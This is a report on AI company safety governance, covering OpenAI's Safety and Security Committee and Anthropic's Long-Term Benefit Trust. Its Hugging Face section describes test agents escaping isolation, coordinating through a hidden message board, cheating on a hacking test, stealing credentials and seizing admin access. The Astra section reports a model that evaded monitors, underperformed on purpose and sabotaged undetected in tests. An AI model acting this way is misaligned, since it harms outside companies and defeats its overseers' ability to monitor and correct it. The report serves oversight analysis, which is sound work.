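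The published text is less clear about how far the committee's power reaches before a release. The committee oversees practices in both model development and deployment, but the strongest measure the clause mentions is halting a release, which leaves internal deployment in doubt. The committee could argue that stopping a training run or restricting internal use also counts as a measure to reduce risk. Managers could reply that the words "up to and including" set an upper limit.

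The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on OpenAI Group's. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and must receive everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given on safety and security. These rules prevent managers from briefing the company's board without informing the chair, but they would not have helped with the launch of ChatGPT, because managers told the directors nothing about it.

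A clause about resources could fill part of that gap. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to its models, research and employees free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute over what is reasonable. The committee could use this right, through the Foundation, to question the people who ran a safety test or ask for engineers to repeat it, but only if its members knew there was something to ask about.

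By late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, a second director had to be serving only on the Foundation's board. The two states describe this commitment differently. California's memorandum applies it to a "current" director, so someone already on both boards would have to leave the company's board. Delaware's summary calls for at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on OpenAI Group's board, so the Foundation could comply by adding a newcomer. The difference took on practical importance when Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee.

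Finally, the attorneys general get notice of certain changes. The Foundation must tell California at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its Class N rights. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, though the memorandum sets no number of days. Notice gives the state time to object or go to court, but no veto. The requirement covers only changes in governance, so OpenAI does not have to notify California before it releases a model or when the committee halts one.

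### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's release procedure is in its Preparedness Framework, which the company first issued in a trial version and revised in April 2025. The framework covers severe risks in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical." OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

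OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has testers first measure what a new model can do. The trial version of the framework gave this work to a Preparedness team, which reported to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different departments. The advisory group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the proposed safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can approve or reject it. Under the framework, the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and can intervene.

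Up to that last step, everyone involved works for the company. If the advisory group recommended another month of work on a model that could help amateurs make a pathogen, Altman could overrule it, and only the committee could then stop the launch. The committee would review the case after the company's leaders had decided, and probably after they had set a launch date.

The committee's power to go beyond the thresholds is particularly useful for risks that the framework does not track. Kolter told O'Brien that his committee was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots' effects on people's mental health. A chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves might fall well below the thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI could release it under the framework alone, but the committee could still order the company to fix it first.

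OpenAI has not updated the framework to reflect the restructuring agreements. Not For Private Gain observed in September 2026 that the text still dated from before the restructuring, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. The framework does not distinguish between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and it leaves out the committee's agreed power to halt a release. It describes the committee as providing "oversight", so an employee who relied on it would not learn that the company may need the committee's approval.

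The framework also lacked standards for the most dangerous models. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for the Critical level before any model reached it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The same month, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, before it had finished the revision. When a policy contains no standard for a model, the committee has to use its own judgement or rely on whatever safeguards the managers propose.

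OpenAI has a second policy that is easier to enforce but covers less. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Under California's law, a company that breaks its own published framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the new framework applies mainly to models released outside the company, and covers internal models only in some cases. Not For Private Gain called it "watered-down" and noted that it omits the commitment to stop developing a Critical model. If the penalties apply only to the new framework, the committee is one of the few checks on whether OpenAI keeps the stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework.

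### What the published terms leave open

The committee's approval right and the mission-only rule both depend on the phrase "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly defined. The phrase plainly covers whether to release a model that can break into computer networks. It is less clear whether it covers decisions to cut the testing budget, move safety researchers to a product team or sell a model to the military. Such decisions could affect safety a great deal, but managers could call them matters of budgets, staffing or sales. Not For Private Gain criticized the mission-only rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests might also conflict with its mission.

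Kolter's broad reading of the phrase is encouraging, but a future chair might read it more narrowly. The resolution of September 2024 and the contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group probably settle some of these questions, but the memorandum quotes only a few words of the resolution. The memorandum entitles California's attorney general to a copy of the contract and any material amendments, so the state can check the terms even though the public cannot. Some confidentiality is reasonable, such as about a weakness in an unreleased model, but it is harder to see what OpenAI protects by withholding a description of the committee's authority.

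The overlap between the boards is a more serious weakness. After the restructuring, all eight of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says shared directors avoid "fragmented governance". They would certainly make a committee order easier to carry out, since the people who gave the order could also vote for it at the company. But the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors is much weaker when those directors would have to remove themselves.

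Three of the committee's four members sat on both boards. On paper, the mission-only rule deals with their divided loyalties, because a director must ignore shareholders' interests on a safety question whichever board they are acting for. In practice, a director who has approved sales targets will find it hard to forget them when reviewing the model that is meant to meet them. Directors on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, but the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide it.

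The Foundation also has its own financial interest in the company. Its 26% stake pays for its charitable work, so a delay that hurts the company also hurts the Foundation. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant would bias the committee's decisions towards speed. The effect on any single release is probably small, because a few months' delay hardly matters over 15 years and a catastrophe could make the warrant worthless. Still, the Foundation gains from the company's growth much as other shareholders do, so its insulation from commercial pressure depends on its directors' duties and on who can dismiss them.

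The Foundation's own board could also override the committee. It decides whether to give up the Class N shares, which give the Foundation control only while it holds them. It could presumably also change the committee's membership. Removing the halt power altogether would break the memorandum, which can end only if both OpenAI and California agree in writing. But the board might be able to replace a stubborn member with a more compliant one without breaking it, and the text doesn't clearly require notice of such a change.

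### Enforcement by the attorneys general

The attorneys general enforce the agreements, and a user who thinks the committee wrongly approved a dangerous model cannot sue to enforce them. Both states made their consent conditional on OpenAI's commitments, and *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports that both reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arises. Jennings told the press that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". California's memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

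The states can enforce specific terms, for example if OpenAI failed to appoint a second Foundation-only director. They can also use their older power to supervise charities, which Not For Private Gain argued would let them intervene if the committee failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons. That would be much harder to prove, because a committee can approve a model that later does harm without breaching its duty. The state would need evidence that its members were careless or had put money first. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to make the committee record its reasons when it makes each important decision, but the memorandum doesn't require this.

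The states' access to information is fairly good by the standards of charity supervision. Senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee twice a year, but companies can train and release several models between meetings. California may also hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. It would need other funding to have specialists examine the tests of a new model. Frazier doubts that attorneys general have the resources to oversee AI companies, and this doubt therefore applies especially to release decisions, where the evidence is technical and there may be only a few days to act.

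Shareholders might also be able to sue if directors broke the mission-only rule, since it is part of the company's charter. But they would be making the unusual complaint that the directors had put too much weight on shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general are more plausible enforcers, though they are more likely to punish a pattern of bad decisions than to stop a particular launch.

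### Strong terms or weak ones

The Delaware Department of Justice, which negotiated the terms, called the committee "a critical decision maker" and said the agreement ensures that the safety mission comes first throughout OpenAI. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), the Office of Senator Chris Coons welcomed a solution that kept a nonprofit in control while leaving the company free to compete. OpenAI claimed "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". All of them had reasons to praise the deal, but the text supports them on several points. The halt power is explicit, it does not depend on the company's thresholds, and the directors who use it are not allowed to consider what it costs investors.

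Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If so, the main change to the committee's authority in October 2025 was that it became much harder to take away.

Much of the detailed criticism comes from Not For Private Gain, though in 2025 it called the Foundation's approval rights over safety the most important improvement on the original plan. Its main objections were that unpublished documents define those rights, that the same people sit on both boards, and that part-time directors cannot supervise a company of thousands without staff of their own. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode who signed its assessments, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, or "just be the words on paper".

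Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, was more hostile. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, written before the deal, argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, whatever the nonprofit's formal rights. On this view, better clauses would hardly help, because legal control had not been enough in 2023.

The two sides disagree partly because they compare the deal with different alternatives. Its terms are clearly strong compared with the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no power over safety, but weaker than the 2019 structure, under which the mission came first in every decision. However, the 2019 structure gave the directors general authority over everything without an agreed procedure with the states for protecting a safety order. A committee with an explicit halt power, and a state that can sue if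 OpenAI removes that power, may well be better placed to stop one dangerous model than the 2023 board was.

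## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: what it has done since October 2025

The public knows of two times the committee formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, its questions or requests for more data before a final review had ended up delaying one. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, says Kolter reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

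Kolter was under oath and had first-hand knowledge, so the delays almost certainly happened. His reference to a final review also suggests that managers bring models to the committee before launch, whereas OpenAI's directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT. The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones, because if managers have to wait for the committee's review, a member can slow a launch just by asking for a test result that nobody has produced.

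Almost everything else about the delays is secret, including which models they affected, when they happened, how long they lasted and why the committee wanted them. A week's wait for a missing test and three months of work on a dangerous ability would both count as a formal delay. Outsiders had no way of noticing either, because OpenAI can postpone a launch without ever having announced a date. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. The public also doesn't know whether the committee questioned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released early in 2026. A watchdog group claimed the release broke California's AI safety law, and OpenAI disputed this.

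It is also not possible to establish whether the two delays came before or after the restructuring of October 2025. When Kolter testified, he had chaired the committee for about 20 months, roughly two thirds of them before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain counts his testimony as evidence that OpenAI is complying with the restructuring agreements, but that follows only if at least one of the delays came after the restructuring. If both came earlier, the committee relied on a board resolution to obtain them, and there is no known case of it using the powers that the two states secured. The dates matter less to the wider question of whether such a body can slow a release at all, since OpenAI's managers waited either way.

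The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Managers may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays that mattered little to the company or that managers were already inclined to make. In court, Kolter again spoke of requests, not orders. We would learn more from a case in which managers objected and the committee insisted. Evidence of an active committee also helped OpenAI's defence against Musk.

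### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated computing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". The harm came before any release, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already developed as a product, was also involved.

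The trouble began in May, while OpenAI was training several research models that worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. Most of the agents were not supposed to have access to the internet or to one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, in a shared service that then became an improvised message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both behaviours in late May.

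On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, but that those on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, and staff resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of that response did not know that the message board existed or what it meant, though others at the company had seen it weeks before.

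By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. They were taking a very difficult test of hacking skill, and some of them searched other companies' systems for the answers. Not For Private Gain reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Over one weekend they carried out more than 17,000 actions there, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also got into a few accounts on other services. Between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to part of it.

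Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring picked up unusual activity on its own network on the 19th, and its investigators linked it to Hugging Face on the 20th. Management understood what was going on more than seven weeks after the first sighting by staff. OpenAI has since admitted that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the incident, and that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

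Most of what the public knows about those seven weeks comes from OpenAI. The company brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week is the right one for studying how the agents behaved, but it leaves out the events that matter most for assessing the company's oversight: the decision of 27 June to let the test continue, the response of 5 July, and the week that passed after the attack before OpenAI realised that its own models were behind it.

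### What the committee could have done about it

Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew anything before OpenAI's investigators made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that it was conducting its review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Managers were also briefing the committee regularly on new security controls, and on 28 July OpenAI promised to go over the finished review with it. OpenAI's detailed account of 26 August does not mention the committee. It is unclear whether its members questioned managers closely or only listened to them.

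The committee could not have used its power to halt a release, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. It would have had to rely on the authority the agreements give it over safety practices during development, and it is unclear how far that authority extends to stopping internal work. If it extends far enough, the thirteen days between the alarm on 27 June and the day the agents obtained Hugging Face credentials were enough time to call an emergency meeting and order a stop.

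Such a meeting would probably not have gone well. The leaders handling the incident did not understand it, and a committee of outsiders would have had to rely on their account. Its members would probably have heard that some agents had overloaded a server and that the security team had fixed the problem. I would not expect part-time directors to realize that this explanation was inadequate when the company's security leaders had not.

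The committee had a better chance before any of this happened, when it could have asked about OpenAI's general rules for testing. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. Staff ran it on many training runs and on most of the company's internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI later calculated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even a director who knew nothing about message boards could have asked which tests ran without monitoring, and why.

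Managers had a financial reason to leave some work unmonitored. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Directors who are not allowed to weigh the cost to investors on a safety question are the right people to challenge that kind of saving, though this is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and the committee might well have agreed with that choice.

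OpenAI's new rules limit what a committee could do in the next emergency. When the monitoring software raises its most severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Part-time directors cannot take part in a decision that fast. The staff on duty need the power to stop a test, and the committee can be useful by setting the rules in advance, checking that staff follow them and deciding when work may resume. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart, but its August account describes no role for the committee in that.

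### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August, two and a half weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, its staff concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra had played no part in the intrusion. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the model's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

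After the intrusion, OpenAI had also stopped one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given, and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The model came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. It went first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking abilities at first.

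OpenAI had some good evidence for its decision. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face intrusion, in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

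OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI noted that the test conditions were artificial and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, the company had just concluded that monitoring would have caught the July intrusion in time, and it was now releasing a more capable model that could sometimes evade such monitoring. Before the release, Not For Private Gain had mentioned press reports that a new technique made Astra smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If those reports were right, OpenAI had traded some safety for performance, a choice in which only the mission may count under the agreements.

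Because the framework still had no safeguards for the Critical level, OpenAI's managers had to decide what a model at that level needed and then whether Astra had it. Not For Private Gain complained that they were improvising "at the moment of need". Nobody had dealt with a model at this level before, so a standard written in 2025 might have been mostly guesswork. But people who write a standard early don't yet know which product it will delay. Without a standard set in advance, approval by somebody outside management becomes much more important.

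OpenAI has not said whether the committee gave that approval. In four safety posts about Astra, dated from 7 August to 3 September, the company described its tests, its pauses and its reasons for releasing the model, but did not mention the committee. The committee probably did review Astra, since Kolter's testimony suggests that a final review is normal, and it would be odd for managers to skip it for the most dangerous model they had ever released. The committee's proceedings are confidential, which may explain why the posts did not mention it. It is unknown whether the committee asked for changes, voted, or had a say in restarting the large training run.

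We can therefore learn little about the committee's power from the delay. By OpenAI's account, its own staff spotted the problem, and the company slowed the work before anyone outside had complained about Astra. A careful company should do this, but it doesn't show what would have happened if managers had wanted to launch in August and the committee had wanted to wait until October.

### Part-time members without a staff

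The committee's members would have to master a great deal of technical material to disagree with managers about a model like Astra. For the Hugging Face intrusion alone, they had to read OpenAI's 37-page technical report and 91 pages from METR and Redwood. All of them are part-time directors. Kolter runs a university department, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora.

The committee has no publicly known staff of its own. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the people it has announced work on grants and general operations. By September it still had no chief executive. The agreements allow the committee to call on OpenAI's employees, including excellent engineers, but they would be checking the work of their colleagues and bosses.

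Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, seemed untroubled by this at the trial. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had forgotten the nonprofit's duty of oversight. Taylor was asked about research, and his answer was partly just an accurate description of who does it. But supervising safety research takes people who understand it, and Taylor did not claim that the nonprofit had hired any.

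The overlap between the boards grew in the summer. On 21 July, the day it disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both boards. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, both of which buy OpenAI's services. D'Angelo, who sits on the committee, has a similar tie, because Quora's chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer. A company that sells access to OpenAI's models would generally like to have the newest one soon, although a customer gains less directly from a launch than a shareholder does and has good reason to dislike an unsafe product. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

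Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September partly addressed both the lack of expertise and the overlap. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has advised the US government, joined the Foundation's board and the committee, and he attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. Kolter had been the only AI researcher on the committee, and having a second makes it more likely that someone will notice a missing test or a weak argument in a risk report. If the four earlier members have all stayed, the committee now has five members, two of whom do not sit on the company's board.

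The appointment also gave the Foundation its second director without a seat on the company's board, about six weeks before the deadline in the restructuring agreements. California's memorandum refers to a "current" director, and Christiano was a newcomer, but even the hostile *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the restructuring, accepts that he met the requirement. It calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI wanted good publicity after the intrusion. OpenAI may well have had that motive, but Christiano's vote on the committee counts the same either way. The more serious limitation is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still also sit on the company's board. Christiano also arrived six days after the release of Astra, so nothing in the committee's known record reflects his influence.

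### Three dismissals and the flow of information

A committee with few members and no staff depends heavily on employees willing to report problems. In early October 2026, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, and that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

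On 9 October, OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it had fired of a "breach of trust" and said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out. It did not say what the information was or what the researchers had done with it.

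The researchers gave a different account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

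The public cannot tell who is right. A company with models that can break into banks has real secrets to protect, and a researcher with honest motives can still break a rule. But OpenAI has asked people to trust its judgement without describing the offence, and the men and woman it dismissed worked on subjects that were awkward for the company that autumn.

The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. The three warned in their letter that OpenAI's internal and public statements about their dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, also reported that they feared a "chilling" effect. An employee who saw this may raise a worry only with a manager, or with nobody. The directors in 2023 relied on private warnings from Murati and Sutskever. The present committee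 may need similar informants, who now have more reason to hesitate.

OpenAI has also divided up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, moving the work on biological and cyber threats into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* sets out the argument that warnings sent to a central team can be filed without being acted on, while specialists who work beside the engineers can act on them. The events of May to July fit that argument fairly well, since one team's observations never reached the leaders who needed them. But the separate team gave the committee a single place to request an assessment from people who were not building the product.

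A newer arrangement could give the committee information that does not come through managers. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules cover conversations with employees, disputes and publication. The committee will still get its information second-hand unless the assessors report to it as well as to managers. If they do, its members will have, for the first time, a technical opinion from people whose careers do not depend on OpenAI.

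### The annual report on OpenAI's mission

The restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not yet published one, and none seems to have appeared by early December, although the company could have released it with little publicity. If OpenAI still has not published it, the company is late on any ordinary reading of "annually".

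Not For Private Gain had hoped the report would explain when and how the committee had used its authority, what managers told it before the Hugging Face intrusion, and what money and staff it has. The group also wanted to know whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, signed in February 2026, and whether the committee would keep its rights after a stock market listing, which OpenAI's finance chief has told employees to expect in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without exposing a weakness in any model. For example, it could give the dates of the two formal delays or state whether the committee approved the release of Astra.

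## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. The trustees could elect directors but had no power to halt model releases. Anthropic expected the board, not the trustees, to make "the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI". The trustees were to stay out of ordinary business and focus on extreme events. For example, they could ensure that managers had an incentive to test new models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to market first.

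Anthropic's early investment documents provided in 2021 for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company worked with outside lawyers to find weaknesses in the plan. Three of those lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, described how the final version works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They had drafted it for Anthropic, so they explain its aims better than its flaws.

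### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

The trust has the same purpose as the company. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, balances its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public benefit. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they therefore have to consider shareholders' returns even on safety questions. A trustee could easily justify replacing directors over a reckless launch under this duty, but the case would be weaker if the risk were small and the lost revenue large.

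Anthropic has reworded its stated public benefit since it was founded. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter used the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The later phrase, "long term benefit", suits trustees who worry about catastrophes, because a product can improve technology and culture and still be dangerous.

Delaware law lets the document creating a purpose trust name who may enforce it in court. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic itself and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They don't mention the public or a state attorney general.

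The right to sue presumably covers only breaches of the trust's terms, not decisions that shareholders simply dislike. But the company and its shareholders, who hold the right, are more likely to object to too much caution than to too little. If the trustees did nothing while Anthropic released a dangerous model, the company would hardly sue them, and shareholders who profited from the launch would have little reason to. At OpenAI, two attorneys general with no financial interest in the company can at least try to challenge such a failure.

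Anthropic's and its lawyers' accounts of the design do not compare it with nonprofit ownership, the form OpenAI had used since 2019, but their reasons for the trust suggest why they preferred it. The founders believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, so they wanted a company that could make profits for investors in the usual way. Anthropic thought a public benefit corporation lacked accountability to anyone but its shareholders, since only they can elect, remove or sue directors. It therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", which needed votes but did not need a large stake or a charity above the company.

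Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's trust gains nothing from a successful launch. It is also easier to change. OpenAI had to negotiate its restructuring with two states, but Anthropic could amend its trust with the agreement of trustees, directors or shareholders. This was convenient for an experiment, but it also meant that Anthropic could weaken the trust without a public official's approval.

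### The Class T share and the path to a majority

The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which only the trust holds. This stock gives the trust the right to elect and remove certain directors, but almost no claim on the company's money. In September 2026 Anthropic combined the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, which did not affect the trust's rights.

Class T also entitles the trustees to advance notice of some major actions. Under the charter in force in 2024, Anthropic had to give them five days' notice before a transfer of stock carrying half the votes or more. By 2026, the actions requiring notice included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. However, the designers mention only notice,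 so the trustees would apparently have to block a decision through the directors they elect, and five days would give them little time to persuade the board, let alone replace it.

The trustees' share of the board was to grow from one seat in five to two and then three, as certain dates passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years. It argued that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that a slow start would leave time to correct mistakes. Investors in its 2023 and later fundraising rounds got a seat of their own.

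The trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board well before the deadline. AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies, obtained the charter from the state of Delaware in 2024. According to its article *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the trustees could elect a second director from July of that year and a third from November. They took much longer to fill the seats.

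The trustees' first director was due in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, until May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board in February 2026. On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. In the announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic said that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. The trustees had gained the right to appoint a majority 17 months earlier.

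The trust-elected majority lasted less than six weeks. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, leaving six directors, three of them elected by the trust. The seat was still empty on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described how the chief executive could normally break a tie. If the directors had split over a launch that summer according to who had elected them, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote, though they might well have split differently. The trustees, whose main power is to choose directors, could have filled the seat at any time but left the trust without a majority for more than four months.

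Outsiders also had trouble working out which directors the trust had elected, because this information was not in the announcement of Liddell's appointment. Kingston, a business ethics professor, first assumed that Liddell was one of the trust's four directors, then thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, instead, which would have made the trust's majority much weaker. By October loops had listed both Amodeis as directors elected by ordinary shareholders and inferred by elimination that the trust had elected Liddell. This inference is more plausible, since the amended charter gave the trust four of the seven seats.

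The trustees took months to find a good director. They could move faster in an emergency, for example by removing a director before finding a permanent replacement. But they have never publicly had to do this, and a board with too few directors may find it harder to make a well-informed decision about a model.

### Trustees who choose their successors

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors. Each serves a one-year term, after which the others decide whether to keep them. Shareholders have no vote in these decisions, but the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new members.

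Trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic states that they own no shares, receive no profits, and are paid only for their time and service. They can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company may refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

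These rules insulate the trustees from investors better than from managers. The company chose the first trustees, has a say in who joins them, and controls the information they need. One-year terms also put some pressure on trustees to get along, because colleagues can decline to renew someone who keeps objecting. But the company cannot simply dismiss a trustee, so five trustees who agreed with each other could defy it for years unless shareholders overrode them.

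| Trustee | Position when joining | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
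| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment, former California judge | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Chris Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | Since October 2026 |

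The trust had its full five members for only a few months. From Matheny's departure in December 2023 until Anthropic's stock market filing in October 2026, it had three or four. Christiano's and Matheny's seats were vacant for more than a year. A small group can still elect directors, but losing one or two more members would have left very few people to act as the main outside check on the company.

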